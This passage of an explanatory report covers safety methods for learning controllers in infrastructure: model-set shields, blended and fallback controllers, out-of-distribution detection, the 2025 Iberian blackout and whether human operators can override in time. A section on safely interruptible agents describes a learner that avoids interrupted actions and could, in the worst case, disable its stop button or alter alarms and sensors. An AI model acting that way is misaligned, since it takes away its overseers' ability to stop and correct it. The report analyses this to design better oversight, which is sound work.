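*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a controller that starts with a set of possible models and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. Whenever a measurement contradicts a model, the controller removes that model from the set, so the extra caution lasts only as long as the uncertainty.

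In the server room, the set would contain the full and the halved cooling effect. At 26 °C, the controller has to choose u = 6 or more in case the effect has halved. A minute later, the temperature will be 25.9 °C if the effect is full and 26.2 °C if it has halved. If the thermometer shows 25.9 °C, the controller rules out the halved effect and can reduce u to about 3.

Each model in the method consists of equations for the plant, a control rule, and a computer-checked proof that the rule keeps the plant safe as long as the equations hold. Software derives two checks from each model. One tests whether an action obeys the control rule, and the other tests whether the plant then behaved as the equations allow.

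The main theorem is that the plant never becomes unsafe, provided that one model in the starting set is accurate and that some action is always safe under every remaining model. Correct measurements cannot contradict the accurate model, so it stays in the set, and any action that is safe under every remaining model is therefore safe under the accurate one. However, a faulty thermometer reading could cause the accurate model to be removed, and a large set may leave no action that is safe under every model.

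Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that prefers actions likely to rule out a model. These actions provide the variation a learner needs, and the system chooses them only from those that are safe under every model in the set.

The method was tested on a simulated cruise control that follows another car, with an unknown factor that changed the effect of the accelerator and brakes. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had no crashes, while an earlier method had 204. It also earned more reward than the earlier method. The unknown factor stayed the same throughout each episode, so the test did not include a controlled system that changes while the controller is running.

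Such a change is the hard case because it can leave the controller with no models. Suppose the controller discarded the half-effect model months ago and then reroutes the water. The next measurement rules out the full-effect model as well. The published algorithm allows an action if every remaining model predicts that it is safe. With no models left, every action meets this condition, so the filter would allow any action just when the plant had become unfamiliar. The theorem assumes this case never occurs, but a real plant needs an explicit rule for it, such as switching to a fallback controller.

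The set of models also has to grow again after a reconfiguration. Fulton and Platzer did something similar in a second simulation, in which a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian. The controller restored the full set between the two tasks. Restoring it is safe if every state in which one task can end is a safe starting state for the next.

### Blending in a safe controller

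Instead of blocking actions, Tian and colleagues mix them. Their method runs a predictive controller, with an approximate model and built-in safety limits, alongside a reinforcement-learning policy that has no model. The plant receives

action = β × safe action + (1 − β) × learned action

where β is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. It starts close to 1 everywhere, so the safe controller does nearly all the work at first. A small network then lowers β in states where it predicts that a different mixture would earn more reward.

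The method did not fail in the first 100 training episodes of any of the four tasks, and after training it controlled the simulated plants much better than the predictive controller alone. The safe controller did not fail either, which suggests that it provided most of the safety.

Tian and colleagues tested how wrong the model could be before failures appeared by changing two characteristics of the simulated patient in the blood-sugar task. Failures appeared only when both characteristics were three eighths of the model's values or less. With the largest errors, all of the first 100 episodes failed. In every case, the safe controller caused the failures because it relied on an inaccurate model.

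This protection is designed to fade. If the learned policy becomes the best one available, the correct value of β is zero and the safe controller no longer has influence. That makes sense for a patient whose body stays the same. But if someone later rearranges a plant, β would still be low in all the familiar states, even though it was lowered because of how the policy performed before the change. Mixing two safe actions can also be dangerous. If one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other right, the mixture can steer into it.

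### Changes that outrun learning

A controller that could learn to handle a new situation may still cause damage before it has done so. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes tightening the safety limits before this happens. The software condenses recent observations into a description of current conditions and forecasts how far that description will move over the next ten updates. It then compares the forecast with the size of past changes from which the controller recovered in time:

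ρ = forecast change ÷ change the controller can handle

If ρ is above 1, the shield lowers its risk limit by λ × (ρ − 1), where λ is a constant. Suppose the limit is normally 0.5 and λ is 0.2. A forecast change of 3 against a capacity of 2 gives ρ = 1.5, so the limit falls to 0.4. One variant subtracts a penalty from the reward for risky actions when ρ is above 1, and another uses both the penalty and the shield.

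The test used the merging simulation, with ten runs of 20,000 steps for each variant. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step. The table gives the rate of safety violations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0690 ± 0.0069 | 0.0840 ± 0.0039 | 0.0698 ± 0.0054 |
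| Penalty only | 0.0560 ± 0.0218 | 0.0415 ± 0.0267 | 0.0598 ± 0.0054 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 ± 0.0118 | 0.0335 ± 0.0167 | 0.0308 ± 0.0064 |
| Both | 0.0440 ± 0.0103 | 0.0535 ± 0.0098 | 0.0402 ± 0.0031 |

The combination had the fewest violations soon after a change, but its interval overlaps that of the shield alone, which did better on the other two measures. The column for the first 1,000 steps is also hard to interpret because conditions changed every second step on average. Each of those windows contained about 500 further changes, so the results don't measure how quickly the controller recovered from any one of them. Tomashevskiy acknowledges this limitation, and also that the evaluation doesn't fully measure how well the car drove.

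Every shield in the test used the forecast, so the test doesn't show how much forecasting helps. The idea still makes sense for infrastructure, where operators often know about a reconfiguration in advance and could tighten the limits before opening a valve, without needing a network to predict the change.

### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex architecture from control engineering pairs a complex controller that nobody can verify with a fallback controller. It switches to the fallback while the fallback can still return the plant to safety, so the proof has to cover only the fallback and the switching rule.

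When to switch to the fallback depends on the plant. Suppose the fallback needs three minutes to start another chiller, the software checks the room once a minute, and the temperature can rise by 0.5 °C a minute. In the worst case, the room warms by 2 °C before the extra cooling arrives, so the switch must happen at 25 °C or below. If rerouting has halved the cooling effect and u can't exceed 8, the fallback is no longer valid, and no switching temperature is low enough.

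Hamadanian and colleagues used a switch of this kind in their web service. When any server's queue exceeded 50 jobs, a fixed rule took over and stopped sending duplicates. It returned control only after every queue had dropped below a safe level of 3. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the system from switching back and forth.

Without this safeguard, delays during exploration could be ten times as long as the worst delays with it, and in some runs the controller never learned to do the task. Once the queues were long enough, every job exceeded even the longest waiting time, so the program duplicated every job and the queues grew further. The controller kept entering states it had never seen and could not stay in any of them long enough to learn the remedy. The fallback worked because the software could stop making duplicates immediately, and stopping them always let the queues drain.

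A switch based on temperature or queue length reacts to danger that is already visible. Other methods are meant to detect unfamiliar conditions earlier. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three warning signals for a learned controller that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. The fallback was a simple rule based on how much video the player had stored.

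Rotman and colleagues compared a learned controller with a simple rule. The controller did better when the network resembled its training data. Across 30 mismatched pairs of training and test data, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than picking a quality at random. Of their three signals, one flagged unusual network speeds, and the other two measured disagreement among five separately trained policies and among five estimates of future reward.

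All three signals improved the average result on mismatched data. Disagreement among policies was clearly the weakest signal, and its average was still worse than random choice. This is probably because several different policies can all be good, so they disagree even in familiar conditions and the alarm threshold has to be set high. Flagging unusual inputs gave the best average and the least bad worst case. Estimates of future reward allowed higher peak results, because they sometimes left the learned controller in charge when it could handle new conditions.

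Each signal reduced performance somewhat in familiar conditions, where false alarms switched control to the weaker rule. To reduce false alarms, the input detector waited for three warnings in a row. A video player makes a decision every few seconds, so this delay hardly matters. In a cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes, the third warning would come ten minutes after the first, long enough for the server room to warm by 5 °C without cooling.

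A particle accelerator is a more demanding case, because a badly steered beam can hit the wall of its pipe. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, simulated a beamline in which a policy, frozen after training, sets the strength of 22 magnets. If the beam's shape looks unfamiliar, control should pass to extremum seeking, which varies the settings slightly, measures the effect on the beam and moves towards better values. This method needs no model of the machine, but it can be slow with 22 magnets and may settle on a mediocre solution.

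The detector is a neural network that compresses 16,000 numbers describing the beam into three, which I'll write as z₁, z₂ and z₃. For familiar beams these cluster around zero, and the distance

√(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)

measures how unusual a beam is. A beam at (1, 2, 2), for example, has a distance of 3. The network learned from 680,000 simulated beams, all produced by small random changes to settings that an expert had tuned.

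Saxena and Scheinker then moved one magnet by up to a metre, which never happened in training. They compared 128 of the resulting beams with 8,192 familiar ones. Most familiar beams had distances of about 2 to 4, while beams from the largest movements had distances of about 5 to 6. The detector was not given the magnet's position, so it picked up the change from the shape of the beam alone.

A threshold between 4 and 5 would separate most of these beams, but the study does not report a false-alarm rate or how far the magnet can move before the alarm sounds. It also leaves for future work a test of the complete system, with the switch operating and the second method controlling the beam. The study therefore demonstrates a warning signal but does not show that switching methods in response to it protects the accelerator.

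Two features of the design deserve more testing. First, the detector was trained on beams near the expert's settings and the policy on a separate set of beams, so a beam can resemble the training data of one but not the other. Second, when the detector flags the policy as unreliable, extremum seeking takes over from the settings that the policy recommended. Extremum seeking also keeps adapting while it runs the machine, so it is a less predictable fallback than the web service's fixed rules.

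### One change can break several bounds

Engineers can combine these methods, but they can multiply the failure rates only if the methods fail independently. If a cap, a filter, a detector and a fallback each failed independently once in 100 dangerous situations, all four would fail together once in 100 million. But if the cap, the filter and the fallback all depend on the same model of the cooling water, a single rerouting can make all three fail at once. With only the detector left, the combination would then fail at least once in 100 dangerous situations.

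One remedy is to check each reconfiguration separately. Engineers could validate a short list of arrangements, each with its own cap, filter model and fallback, and the controller could switch only between these. A plant with ten machines may need only a dozen of its 1,024 on-off combinations. The controller would load the new arrangement's bounds before switching.

While a valve is moving, the plant is in neither arrangement, so the stricter bounds should apply. In the server room, those are the bounds for the halved cooling effect, and they cover the whole movement as long as the effect stays between half and full. This works when the controller itself makes the change. If a technician opens a bypass valve by hand, the software has to detect from the temperatures that its model no longer fits, and the room may already be warming by then.

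## Can a human operator take back control in time?

When the automatic bounds fail, or nobody has built them for the plant's current arrangement, the remaining safeguard is a human operator who overrides the controller. This only works if the operator can do it before the plant reaches a dangerous limit.

### Twenty-four minutes in a server room

To override the system, someone has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, and then the plant has to respond. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), lists similar steps and adds some that are easy to forget, such as checking that the alarm is genuine, getting approval and confirming that the danger has passed. They argue that the total time these steps take matters more to an operator than a detector's accuracy.

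Suppose a server room loses its cooling when it is 6 °C below its temperature limit, then warms by 0.25 °C a minute. It reaches the limit in 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 minutes. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for three versions of this fault.

| Step | Spare chiller ready | Spare chiller switched off | Alarm set 2 °C higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Diagnosing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Deciding | 2 | 2 | 2 |
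| Acting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant's response | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 29 | 27 |
| Time to spare | 5 | −5 | −3 |

The operator responds equally quickly in all three cases but takes back control in time only in the first. In the second, the controller has switched off the spare chiller to save energy, and the chiller takes 15 minutes to restart. In the third, the alarm sounds after a rise of 3 °C instead of 1 °C.

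A controller can also shorten the 24 minutes. If it learns to run the room 3 °C warmer, only 12 minutes remain. If it also doubles the rate of warming by moving computing work into the room, that falls to 6 minutes. Both changes may save electricity without setting off an alarm, so engineers have to recalculate the available time for every configuration the controller can create.

### Twenty-four seconds on the Spanish grid

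On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16, and 928 a second later. The losses raised the voltage, which made more generators disconnect. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

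The operators had shunt reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage when connected to the grid. Connecting some of them had helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Connecting the rest could have helped, but the operators had to switch the reactors manually and couldn't do it in time.

The operators had disconnected some of those reactors only minutes earlier because the voltage was too low during a series of oscillations, Power Magazine reports. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* points out that standard measures for damping the oscillations also made the later high voltage worse. The operators' correct response to the oscillations therefore left them less able to deal with the high voltage that followed.

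Automatic systems could not stop the cascade either. They cut off some customers' supply, which is the usual remedy for a shortage of generation, but high voltage had caused the cascade. An automatic fallback has to suit the fault as well as act quickly.

ENTSO-E does not list a learning controller among the causes of the blackout. The blackout is still evidence of how quickly a grid can fail and how little manual switching can do once the failure starts.

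### Which plants can wait for a person

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) writes that an operator can shut down an industrial plant manually if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure takes only a few seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, they shouldn't build the plant.

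Between these extremes, operators may buy time with a few actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking. This requires frequent training on a realistic simulator. If the response needs more actions than a person can complete in time, some must be automated. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would automate it anyway.

A building's cooling plant can therefore often rely on a person to take back control, if the total in the time budget is comfortably below the time left. Voltage control on a grid, and any network process that fails within seconds, need an automatic fallback instead, such as the switching methods already described, with a person supervising it.

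The supervisor can still do useful work on a slower timescale. The voltage in Spain had been varying noticeably since 10:30, two hours before the cascade. During such a period, the supervisor can bring reserves into service and check that the fallback suits the current arrangement. Later, the supervisor can decide when the learning controller should resume.

### Why supervision weakens

Even 24 minutes may be too short for an operator who has not been following the plant. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm without that preparation has to act on very little information. If diagnosis takes 15 minutes instead of 7, the operator needs 27 minutes to respond to the first version of the server-room fault, which is too long.

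Having operators watch the system constantly is not a solution. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Plants therefore need audible alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

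A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a fouled pipe slowly reduces the flow of cooling water, and the controller keeps the room temperature constant by raising the pump's speed from 60% to 100% over several weeks. When the temperature starts to rise, the pump is already at full speed. An operator who could see the pump's speed as well as the temperature would have had weeks of warning.

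Operators lose manual skills they don't use. When an experienced operator changes a process by hand, the process reaches the new level smoothly after a few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. Someone who has only monitored for years may have become a beginner, and can't easily tell whether an oscillation comes from the fault or from their own corrections. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

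Operators also need to know which controller is in charge. The X-15 pilot Michael Adams seems to have misread which mode his display was in. In tests at the hotel, most of the cooling units wrongly reported that the learned controller was active. An operator who believed this might have switched off the learned controller and waited for an improvement, even though that controller was not in charge.

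Bainbridge's sources date from between 1950 and 1981, so her figures are rough guides for a modern control room. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to her argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to look for places where the problems persist. Case studies can show that a problem still exists, but finding out how many minutes a present-day operator needs to take over a cooling plant requires a drill.

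### A controller that has changed since the training

Bainbridge points out that a supervisor of complex operations has to know what correct behaviour looks like. A learning controller can make that knowledge out of date.

Suppose that when the operators trained, the controller made one surprising choice a month, and half of these were faults. After a summer of learning, it makes 20 a month, mostly because it has found new ways to save energy. Faults are no more common than before, so only one surprise in 40 is now a fault. Operators who investigate every surprise will waste most of their effort, but they will miss faults if they stop investigating.

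The operators' responses may be out of date too. Like a fallback controller, an operator who takes over by hand relies on a learned sense of how large a correction to make and how long to wait. If the self-learning controller has opened extra valves since the operator was trained, so that each action has a much larger effect, the familiar correction may be far too strong.

If a controller stays frozen between releases, the owner can retrain the operators at each release, but this isn't practical when the controller updates nightly. The owner could instead limit how far its behaviour may move from the version the operators practised with, and require new training before it goes further. Bainbridge similarly suggests that any computer whose decisions people have to check in detail should use methods and a pace they can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. For a learning controller,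 this would mean giving up some of the savings it was installed to find.

Training for specific faults also has limits, because trainers cannot simulate faults they have not thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. After an update, these are likely to remain useful for longer than a memorised sequence of switches.

### What a controller learns from an override

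An override can also change what the controller does after it regains control. Suppose an action yields a reward of 10 when nobody interferes and 0 when an operator interrupts it, and operators interrupt it half the time. A learner that includes the interrupted attempts in its average estimates the action's value at 5, and will choose another action worth 7 instead.

A self-learning controller may learn to avoid actions that operators interrupt, which may be useful if those actions were dangerous. But operators also interrupt for reasons unrelated to the action, such as a technician working on a pump. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. These interruptions give the robot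 a reason to stay indoors, although its owners want the boxes carried in. In the worst case, such a learner might find a way to disable the stop button. An infrastructure controller that can alter alarm settings or sensors would have more ways to do this than a warehouse robot.

Deleting the interrupted periods from the training data can introduce a different bias. If operators interrupt an action only on hot days, when it is dangerous, the remaining records show it working well every time.

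Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the controller's own policy. The controller has to follow a substitute policy, such as stopping, and the record looks as if the controller had chosen to do so. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

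Whether this works depends on how the algorithm values an action that leads to further choices. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, uses the update

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the *best* next action)

where α is the speed of learning and γ sets how much future rewards count. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the next action the controller *actually takes*. Suppose an action leads to a state in which continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and operators force a stop half the time. Ignoring γ and any immediate reward, Q-learning values the first action at 10, because continuing is the best next step. Sarsa values it at 5, because it averages in the forced stops.

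Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the controller's own policy instead of the forced action.

The proof has several conditions:

- The plant has a finite number of states, and the controller can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the steps of learning shrink at a suitable rate.
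- The controller never stops exploring, so it tries every action in every state again and again, although it explores less and less often.
- An interruption signal does not always take effect. The probability that it does stays below 1 and approaches 1 over time.

The last condition would be awkward in a control room. In one schedule that meets it, the probability that an interruption signal takes effect at step t can be at most 1 − c/log(t), where c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, about 7% of signals would fail at the millionth step, which a controller that acts every five minutes reaches after nine and a half years. The software draws at random again at each step, so a second attempt would probably work, but five minutes later. A smaller c makes failures rarer, but the controller then explores less in the states where people interrupt it. A real emergency stop has to work every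 time, so this proof would not cover one that interrupted the controller every time it reached a particular state.

The result is a theorem about tables of values for a plant whose rules stay fixed. It does not cover deep neural networks or a plant that changes as the controller rearranges it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every algorithm can easily be made safe in this way, and mention policy-search methods, which include PPO.

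Even Q-learning needs accurate records. If an operator blocks an action but the result is still logged under that action, Q-learning will average in the zeros from the blocked attempts and arrive at a value of 5. The log has to show what the equipment did and who ordered it, as the hotel system's recorder now does.

A safely interruptible controller also has no reason to prepare the plant for a handover, for example by keeping a spare chiller running, because it plans as if nobody will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem for planned interruptions, such as an hour's stop every night, and say that it may need a completely different solution.

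### Choosing when to take over

Operators can take back control before an emergency. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study a supervisor who can run a project with AI assistance or leave it to an autonomous AI agent. In their model, human control costs more, and so does each handover between the two. Each error makes further errors more likely for a while, so errors come in clusters.

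For example, suppose an agent normally makes one error every ten hours, a rate of 0.1 per hour. Each error adds 0.2 to the rate, and this increase halves every hour. After two errors in quick succession, the rate is 0.5. If three hours then pass without an error, it falls to 0.15. A supervisor who follows this model would keep control for a while after the work looks normal again, then return it to the agent.

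Yan and colleagues tested whether errors cluster in observational records of AI coding agents by comparing predictions that used earlier errors with predictions that did not. In 78 test sessions with 52 errors, using earlier errors raised the likelihood of the observed timing by the equivalent of about 21% per error (90% interval 6 to 40%). It also improved predictions on a second set of 9,017 decisions by AI agents, of which 270 were failures. They call these analyses exploratory and the error labels in the coding records provisional.

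The evidence on when to take over comes entirely from simulation. When the agent started in control, the learned handover policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout (higher is better). When the human started in control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the human in control throughout. The share of time under human control depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors. When the agent started in control, that share was 0.9% at half the standard strength, 46% at the standard strength and 74% at 1.5 times the standard strength.

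These percentages can't be applied directly to a cooling plant. The simulation assumes that human checking reduces errors and that the supervisor hears of each error promptly. It also keeps the AI's policy fixed, while a controller that learns could change so much that its past errors become a poor guide to its future ones.

The model doesn't cover emergency stops either. The supervisor chooses a rate of switching, and the handover then happens at a random time. At a rate of six per hour, the average wait is ten minutes, and there is about a 9% chance that the handover takes more than 24 minutes. Random timing is reasonable for planning how much supervision a project needs, but an operator whose server room is overheating needs a switch that works immediately.

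Thapa and colleagues focus on critical infrastructure and distinguish nominal from effective control. An operator who has the formal right to overrule an AI system may still be unable to do so because its reasoning is opaque, the handover is badly designed or the system acts faster than anyone can approve its actions. They call the last problem the "speed-oversight gap".

Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, of which 40 deal with control authority. The review mainly concerns large general-purpose AI models and agents, and doesn't measure how long operators take to intervene. Its source counts reflect how much has been written about each problem, and they warn against reading them as the frequency of incidents. The distinction between nominal and effective control still applies to a self-learning controller. The Spanish grid operators had nominal but not effective control, because they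 had full authority over reactors that they couldn't connect in time.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies them for the organisation that will use it.

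As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

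The article sets no time limit for any of this. A provider could supply a clear display and a working stop button for a process that fails in 24 seconds, and the operator would still be too late. Because the oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risk, and the measures must suit the setting, there is a good argument that such a system would also need an automatic fallback to comply. But the article doesn't state this, so providers have to work it out themselves.

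The "safe state" in Article 14 refers to the AI system, not the equipment it controls. If the software stops cleanly but leaves three chillers off, it has halted safely in a narrow sense while the room keeps warming.

### A usable override

The person on shift needs the authority to switch the controller off without asking for approval, and should not be blamed if the alarm turns out to be false. At Google's data centres, operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. The off switch should not depend on any computer, network or sensor that the controller can alter.

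The display should show which controller is in charge, what the equipment is actually doing, how the plant is arranged and how hard the machines are working. An estimate of the minutes left before the nearest limit would probably help more than another temperature graph.

The time an operator needs to take back control has to be measured in drills, from the start of the fault until the plant is recovering. It should be clearly shorter than the time available in the worst configuration the controller is allowed to choose. Otherwise, the first response has to be automatic.

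Bainbridge suggests that operators practise by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. On a self-learning plant, they should practise with the current arrangement, including after any large change in the controller's behaviour. Manual periods may also help the controller by adding variation to its records, as long as the log marks them as manual.

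Finally, the operator needs a safe fallback state. Before each reconfiguration, the software should check that the fallback works in the new arrangement and that the plant can reach it in time. In the server room, where an override takes 29 minutes once the spare chiller is off, the controller should not be allowed to switch that chiller off when only 24 minutes are available.
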